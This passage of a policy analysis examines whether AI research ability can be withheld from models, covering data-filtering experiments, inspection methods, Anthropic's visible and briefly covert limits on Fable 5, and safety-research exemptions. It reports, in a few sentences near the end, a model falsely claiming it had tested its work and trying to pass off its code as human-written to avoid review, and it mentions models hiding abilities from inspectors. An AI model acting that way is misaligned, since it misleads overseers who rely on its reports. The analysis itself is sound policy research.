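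The newest result is from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which went beyond filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it used some of the discarded medical documents to take one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject, and caused a smaller loss in general knowledge.

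The table shows how much of the knowledge came back after retraining in each experiment. Comparisons between rows mean little because each group tested different models and defined recovery differently.

| Experiment | Largest model | What it withheld | Retraining needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered documents | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | More than 10 times as much as with safeguards added after pretraining |
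| Rathi and Radford, filtered words | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | 13 times as much as after RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues, deleted weights | 254 million weights | Biology | 7 times as much as after RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and negative lessons | 1.03 billion weights | Medicine | 14 times as much as after filtering and RMU |

Withholding knowledge during pretraining clearly lasts longer than removing it afterwards. But the amounts are still small. The 2.09 million tokens in the last experiment are about 0.01% of what that model read in pretraining. The models tested are also far smaller than frontier models. So far, filtering has worked better on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter.

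### Why machine learning may be harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as a readiness to write abuse. AI research ability depends only partly on such precise knowledge. Advice on setting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, appears mostly in machine learning texts. But models learn to trace a fault through a long program, or to check whether the difference between two averages is just noise, from text on many subjects. Rathi and Radford concede that their classifier finds text about a subject, which is not always the text that makes a model capable at it. This mismatch is probably small for medicine and large for AI research, which depends heavily on ordinary coding skill.

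The boundary would also be hard for a classifier to find. "Transformer" can mean a network design or a piece of electrical equipment, and "regression" appears in economics, psychology and medicine. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in the weapons experiment caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. If a filter for machine learning worked equally well on a collection of 10 trillion tokens, 0.5% of them about machine learning, it would discard about 111 billion tokens, of which 62 billion were about other subjects. It would still miss a billion tokens about machine learning, equivalent to 100,000 research papers of 10,000 tokens each.

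A capable model might also rediscover what the filter removed. A model that can program and has access to a chip can train small networks, vary the settings and see what works, whereas it can't work out which mutations help a virus spread without laboratory experiments. About half of the pretraining improvements in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible with eight chips. Nobody has measured how quickly a model without machine learning knowledge would recover it this way.

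The machine learning literature is also public, which removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues rely on most, the difficulty of finding good data. They accept that a person who can retrain a model for 100 steps can easily continue for thousands. Creating their data set of related biology and its test questions cost more than $200,000, and real weapons data would be harder to obtain. But anyone can download 30,000 machine learning papers, which would contain about as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used in their retraining.

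These experiments also assume that the person trying to restore the knowledge is an outsider with a copy of the weights. In AI research, the developer has the most to gain from restoring it, and has the chips, staff and discarded text to do so. Rathi and Radford think a developer could restore filtered material fairly efficiently, which they see as an advantage because a company could offer a full version to trusted users and a filtered one to everyone else. Under a ban on research ability, this would also make it easy for developers to break the rule.

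Finally, a model can use knowledge that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant abstract, and the filtered models answered them well when given it. A method that scrambles the network's signals for unwanted text prevented this, but no defence worked when they combined retraining with supplied text. Reading papers is a normal part of an AI research agent's work, so a filter would delay such an agent less than it would delay a person asking an offline model about pathogens. However, the test required only finding an answer in a passage, and running a research project from unfamiliar papers is much harder. A developer could also block such papers when a user supplies them, but that would restrict how people use the model without reducing its abilities.

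A thorough filter would also make a model less useful for the safety research that supporters of a slowdown want to speed up. Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive people, sabotage work or cheat on its training tasks. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to filtering out machine learning text, though its aim is to make the model behave better. A filter for all of machine learning would also remove the methods for detecting deception.

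### Withholding practice instead of facts

Supporters of withholding can reply that these objections mostly concern factual knowledge, while research skill comes from practice. A student who has read every paper on training networks may still design poor experiments, and the same may be true of a model. The recent jump in models' TasteVal scores supports this reply if the jump came from changes in how companies train models to work as agents, as seems plausible.

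*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* describes how a company could train models to do parts of AI research. Many of a researcher's daily tasks are repetitive and time-consuming, and a company can often produce many examples of them with a way of scoring each attempt. It could also record what its researchers type and train a model to imitate them. According to the article, this would probably be easier than automating the whole research process, and companies trying to speed up their own research are probably doing it already.

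Unlike papers, recordings of a company's researchers and logs of its failed experiments are not public, which helps a regulator. If the company never trained a model on them, an outsider could not download them to supply the missing practice.

Other practice tasks are easier to obtain. *ResearchGym* (2026) turns published machine learning papers into tasks for agents. Each task gives the agent a research goal, limits on the experiments, and a results table with blanks for the agent's method. One task comes from a paper on teaching a network to recognise new categories without forgetting old ones. A program selected material from 1,387 candidate papers, and people then checked the results, cleaned up the code and wrote each description. This work makes such tasks expensive, but companies could hire people to do it or use AI for more of it.

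Even if AI research tasks are withheld, a model that practises repairing large programs learns much of what an AI research engineer needs, and no sensible rule would remove software repair from training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that practice on tasks with checkable answers could speed up narrow work, such as making training more efficient, but doubts that this would lead to explosive progress. If that is right, withholding these tasks would slow the current acceleration, but practice on them would probably not have caused an intelligence explosion anyway.

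A company could test the reply directly. It would train two copies of one pretrained model with the same reinforcement learning, except that the second copy would get tasks from other fields in place of tasks about neural networks. If the second copy scored much lower on tests such as RSI Bench and about the same on a general index, withholding practice would work. If it scored only slightly lower on those tests, its ability at AI research would come mostly from general skill. The company should then retrain the second copy on AI research tasks and count how many it needed to catch up. None of the experiments on biology and medicine tested this, because they all withheld text and not practice.

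### What inspectors would check

A rule about training data could take effect before a model exists, which is its main advantage over a test of ability. Inspectors could look at the text and the list of practice tasks before the run begins. They would have to examine the following:

1. The filter itself, including the classifier, its threshold, and samples of what it kept and discarded.
2. The library of reinforcement learning tasks, including how each one scores an attempt.
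3. Records of the compute used, to confirm that the company did not continue training on undeclared data.
4. The finished model's scores on AI research tests, before and after a short period of retraining.

Sampling the filtered text can miss a large amount of machine learning material. If inspectors read 3,000 random documents and find no machine learning in them, they can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 0.1% of the collection. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, that could still be up to about 10 billion tokens. To lower that limit to 1 billion, they would have to read 30,000 documents. Inspectors could also add a few papers containing invented findings to the raw collection, then ask the finished model about them. If the model knew the findings, either the filter missed the papers or the company did not use the filter. Practice tasks should be easier to review because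 there are far fewer of them than documents.

Retraining would be the easiest part to hide. A common estimate of the operations needed is 6 × weights × tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for the retraining in the weapons experiment. That is roughly 1/800 of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaties. O'Brien and colleagues did each run in about 17 hours on two chips. Retraining a frontier model would take more computation, but probably still far less than its original training. Inspectors would therefore need access to the company's computer logs, because counting its chips would reveal very little.

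Brief retraining can help expose a model that hides its research ability. The experiments on biology and medicine suggest that such a model would improve quickly. When a model has unlearned a subject through RMU, retraining restores its performance almost at once, because the knowledge is still there. Models trained without the material improve more gradually. Quick improvement isn't conclusive, since a model that is good at programming but was never trained on AI research might also learn it quickly.

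The method of reserved weights also requires a check that the developer has not kept the full model. Shilov and colleagues point out that a single training run produces two versions of a model, one before the deletion and one after, and they would offer the full version to trusted users, such as medical researchers. If the reserved weights held AI research skill, the developer would own a prohibited model until it deleted them, and for longer if it had kept a copy. An inspector can easily confirm that the weights in the released version are zero, but proving that no copy of the full version exists is much harder. A legislator would therefore have reason to prefer filtering, even though it deals less well with mislabelled text.

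## Can a limit on AI research spare AI for other sciences?

Nobody has shown that a developer can leave machine learning skill out of a strong model, so for now a developer who wants to limit AI research has to block the requests that use that skill. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This appears to be the only large attempt to limit help with AI development in a model on general sale, and it gives some idea of how such a limit would affect people in other fields.

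### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, but it has more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities), and frontier language model development. The last includes building pretraining pipelines, writing the software that spreads a training run across many chips, and designing chips for machine learning.

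Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." In the same document, Anthropic concludes that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Both can be true because a model can help a rival noticeably without doubling anyone's pace. But a law that applied only above Anthropic's own threshold would not have covered Fable 5.

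When a classifier flagged a request on one of the other subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. For AI development, Anthropic planned a limit that users could not see, in which Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage, which names three possible methods:

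- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the developer can apply to flagged requests only.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

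Researchers found the passage on page 13 of a 319-page document within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought the limit would affect medicine, and gave the example of a model becoming "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

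In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. The day after the release, the company apologised and said it would use one. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had hidden the limit because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust than a hidden one, which can be narrower. In the full statement, reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

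The 0.03% estimate therefore applies to a limit that Anthropic withdrew within days, and the company does not seem to have published an estimate for the visible version. A government would face the same trade-off. It could hardly enforce a secret rule on which questions scientists may ask, and a public rule would have to block more harmless requests to be as hard to evade.

### What the limit does now

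Anthropic has kept the limit in its later model, Fable 5.1. In October 2026, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still listed "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 pass to an Opus model. Its examples are training infrastructure, chip design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. The classifiers that trigger the switch check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an old training script in a shared folder could cause one.

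Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have classifiers that can decline requests, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic sets these separately for each model and subject, and doesn't say which of the four models limit help with AI development. When software sends requests to Claude directly, each refusal names a category. Anthropic says the AI development category covers requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", and acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger it.

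Anthropic says that false positives are lowest in three categories, one of which is AI development, but it gives no rates. Nobody else appears to have published a test of the classifier's accuracy. Even if the false positive rate is low, most flagged requests could be harmless. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are for frontier model development. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest would flag about 2,900 requests, or 0.03% of the total, and about 2,000 of them would be harmless.

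In discussing cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. The biology classifier is meant to cover much of drug design, so when a chemist working on a new medicine gets Opus instead of Fable 5.1, that isn't a false positive by this definition, even though Anthropic doesn't object to the chemist's work.

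Outsiders could test part of this now that refusals are visible. If they sent 300 harmless machine learning requests and received no refusals, they could be 95% confident that the refusal rate for such requests was below about 1%. Testing what the classifier misses would be harder, because testers would have to ask for real help with a frontier model, which Anthropic's terms restrict.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have limited effect on the recursive loop. Anthropic's own researchers kept the unrestricted model, the asymmetry that Howard objected to. Approved partners also had more freedom because Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms. Blocked customers still received help from Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering for two research projects in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. There is no public evidence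 that the limit slowed any rival.

### Five requests and two rules

Anthropic has in effect described its limit both by method, in its list of training infrastructure, chips and kernels, and by purpose, in its phrase about competing models. A legislator would have to choose between the two, and scientists would face quite different restrictions under each.

Suppose a rule based on method bans help with training large neural networks, speeding up the routines they run on, and designing their practice tasks. A rule based on purpose bans any help intended to build or improve a frontier model. The table applies both rules to five requests and shows what Anthropic's descriptions suggest Fable 5.1 would do with each.

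| Request | Rule based on method | Rule based on purpose | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model of protein structures | Banned if the model is large | Allowed | Probably passes it to Opus 5 under the biology limit |
| Speed up an attention kernel | Banned | Depends on which model will use it | Probably allowed on common chips |
| Design a reinforcement learning task | Banned | Depends on which model will practise it | Unclear, since the listed examples don't include it |
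| Debug distributed training for a weather model | Banned if the model is large | Allowed | May pass it to an Opus model |
| Study the internals of an open model | Allowed | Allowed if the aim is understanding | Probably allowed |

The protein request shows that a limit on AI research may not be the main obstacle for a scientist. Anthropic says that Fable 5 passes molecular design requests to Opus 5 and is not yet usable for professional drug development, a restriction it imposed because of the risk of biological weapons. Concerns about biological weapons and AI research also overlap, since Anthropic's tests for help with novel weapons include predicting the properties of virus shells, a task that combines biology with machine learning. A biologist could therefore lose access even if a law exempted all scientific machine learning from a limit on AI research.

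An attention kernel is code that computes how strongly each part of an input should influence the others. Protein models and chatbots both use attention, so the same kernel can serve either one. Someone who asks an AI system to write a kernel may not know who will use it, particularly if they plan to publish it. A rule based on purpose could cover a kernel written for a frontier company and exempt the same kernel in a public library, although the company could download it.

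For the reinforcement learning task, a better rule than either of these would depend on the skill the task teaches and the model that will learn it. A chemist might train a small model to plan the synthesis of a molecule, with a simulator as the grader, and that task teaches chemistry. A task in which a model has to repair a failing training run teaches AI research, even if its designer works at a university and intends no harm.

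The two rules differ most on the weather request. A large weather model can run on hundreds of chips, and an engineer who wants to know why the run keeps stalling needs the same help as an engineer at a frontier company. The two might paste identical code and error messages. A classifier that reads only the request has to treat them alike, so it either blocks the forecaster or helps the company. Better training data wouldn't solve this, because the request doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

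That information is available at the level of the organisation. A provider could ask a weather service to register, check its identity, and then relax the limit for its staff. Anthropic estimated that its original limit would mostly affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the number to check might be manageable. A determined competitor could still pose as a weather service, though. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillation often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts.

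A law could also allow help with distributed training for any purpose below a set number of training operations, and require organisations to register larger runs. Most scientific models would then need no permission. As with compute caps, though, the threshold would become less effective as algorithms improved.

Both rules mostly spare the study of an open model's internals, because a researcher who records a network's internal signals to see whether it represents a lie differently from a mistake is not training a large model. The results can still help developers, however. Steering vectors, one of the methods Anthropic planned to use to weaken Fable 5's answers, depend on knowing which internal signals go with which behaviour, and a developer could use the same knowledge to make a model reason better.

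### What other sciences gain

Scientists use machine learning to find patterns in data and to replace slow simulations, so a model that is good at building neural networks can help them directly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 trained a network to produce an elevation map of a third of the surface of Venus. The data were radar images that NASA's Magellan spacecraft took more than 30 years ago and an existing map of a fifth of the planet. The new map shows details two to three kilometres across, compared with 10 to 20 before, and its heights are up to 25% more accurate. Anthropic released the map for future missions to use. Fable 5.1 did this while its limit on AI development was in force, so the limit doesn't block all training of neural networks.

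The second example is closer to the boundary. Mythos 5.1, the version for approved partners, wrote kernels for seven open models that biologists use to analyse proteins and DNA. The models ran between 1.4 and 2.5 times as fast with identical outputs. Anthropic estimates that this cuts chip costs by 30 to 60% in analyses that run a model thousands of times. That is consistent with the speed-ups, since a model that runs 2.5 times as fast needs 40% of the chip time. The work took days, while a team of specialists would take weeks, and university laboratories often can't afford such a team.

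Under a rule based on method, both examples would probably be illegal if their networks were large enough for the rule to cover. ProGen2, the fastest-improving model of the seven, has 6.4 billion weights and processes proteins much as a chatbot's network processes text. Language model developers would want the same kind of speed-up.

Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Frontier developers want the same thing from an AI researcher: better performance from a smaller network. The claim is hard to evaluate because Anthropic announced it before publishing the results. All three examples come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

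A dispute in September 2026 shows why claims about AI's benefits to science need checking. Anthropic announced, Reuters reported, that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have contributed a useful analysis to a discovery that was already well under way.

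Credit matters here because a ban's harm to science is the difference between what researchers would achieve with the model and without it. Science loses little if a ban delays an enzyme that the Copenhagen group would have described a few months later, and more if it prevents a kernel that no university laboratory could have afforded. The enzyme case is also weak evidence about machine learning, since a model could help to interpret biological data without being able to train another model, so it is a better argument against a limit on general capability than against a limit on AI research.

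### Safety research

Weather forecasting shares some tools with AI development, but AI safety research shares nearly all of them. To find out whether a change in training makes a model more honest, a researcher trains versions of the model with and without the change and compares them. A developer who wants the model to write better code runs the same kind of experiment but scores the models on their code. The Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap in an experiment on supervising stronger models were doing safety research, and they succeeded because of their AI research ability. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, presented in August 2026, used the same ability to reduce alignment failures, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

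A ban without an exemption would therefore remove one of the quicker ways to solve the safety problems that many of its supporters want time to solve. Supporters who expect the ban to last for decades may accept that, since human researchers would have that time to work. The loss would be much more serious in a pause of a year or two.

Lambert adds that people outside the leading companies also need access. He builds open models partly to help the public understand the technology, and he considers such work important to its safety. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worry limits on Fable 5 would prevent academics from testing the model. An exemption only for frontier companies' safety teams would leave outsiders to check those companies' claims with weaker tools.

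The main argument against exempting safety research is that its results often make models more useful. The feedback methods used to train chatbots to follow instructions began partly as alignment research, and they made chatbots far easier to sell. A better way of supervising a strong model would also make it more capable, because its developer could train it on tasks that people can't grade.

A rough calculation shows how much an exemption might allow. Suppose a company has 100 units of human research effort, with 80 spent on capability and 20 on safety. Suppose also that AI makes any work it is used for four times as productive, and that half of the safety results also improve capability.

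| Use of AI | Safety output | Capability output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 |
| Safety research only | 80 | 120 |
| Safety research, plus 30 units of capability work that the company calls safety | 80 | 210 |
| All research | 80 | 360 |

With an honest exemption, safety research goes four times as fast and capability progress speeds up by a third. If the company relabels some of its capability work as safety research, capability progress more than doubles, so a weak definition of safety does more damage than the overlap between the two fields. Someone who fears fast capability progress in itself would have good reason to reject such an exemption. Someone who cares more about the balance between safety and capability might still want it, because even with the relabelling the company produces 38 units of safety research for every 100 of capability, compared with 22 when it uses no AI at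 all or uses AI for everything. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on AI being as good at safety research as at the rest of AI research.

That condition may not hold, because safety research needs trustworthy results and a flawed experiment can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes one case in which the model falsely said it had tested its work from end to end, and another in which it tried to claim that a human had written its code to avoid a second review. Errors like these slow down ordinary engineering, but they could reverse the conclusion of a study on whether a model deceives people.

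### How an exemption could work

The form of an exemption depends on what the law prohibits. If it prohibits a use, as Khanna's planned bill mostly does, an agency can approve particular projects, and those projects can use the same model as everyone else. If it prohibits the ability, an exemption lets somebody own a model that is illegal for others. The Sanders and Casar bill bans possession as well as use, so its exemption would have to name who may hold such a model.

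A laboratory that holds a copy of a model without classifiers risks letting others use it. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Someone trying to steal a model for AI research would face the same defences. Every exempt laboratory adds a place from which the weights could leak, and a copy without classifiers would help with any kind of AI research.

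Anthropic's programme for biologists is the nearest existing model for an exemption. Anthropic runs it with the US government and has begun giving life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, with the biology safeguards relaxed for professional research and the others left in place. A separate programme already lets approved defenders of computer networks use some Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity limits, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have no equivalent, so a safety researcher whom the classifier blocks can report the mistake or use Opus.

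A programme for safety researchers would be harder to run, because checking who people are does not show what they are working on. A virologist at a public health institute is unlikely to be building a weapon, but a safety researcher at an AI company has colleagues who would like to use the same results, and may move to their team next year. The publication rule that AI Futures Project proposed for safety compute would help, but a few safety results, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish.

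Exemptions for other sciences need fewer conditions, at least when the model is specialised and inspectors can check its training data. It is harder to exempt a laboratory that wants a general assistant to write its kernels and train its networks. The laboratory needs the prohibited ability for a harmless purpose, but an inspector could verify that purpose only by watching how the laboratory used the model.
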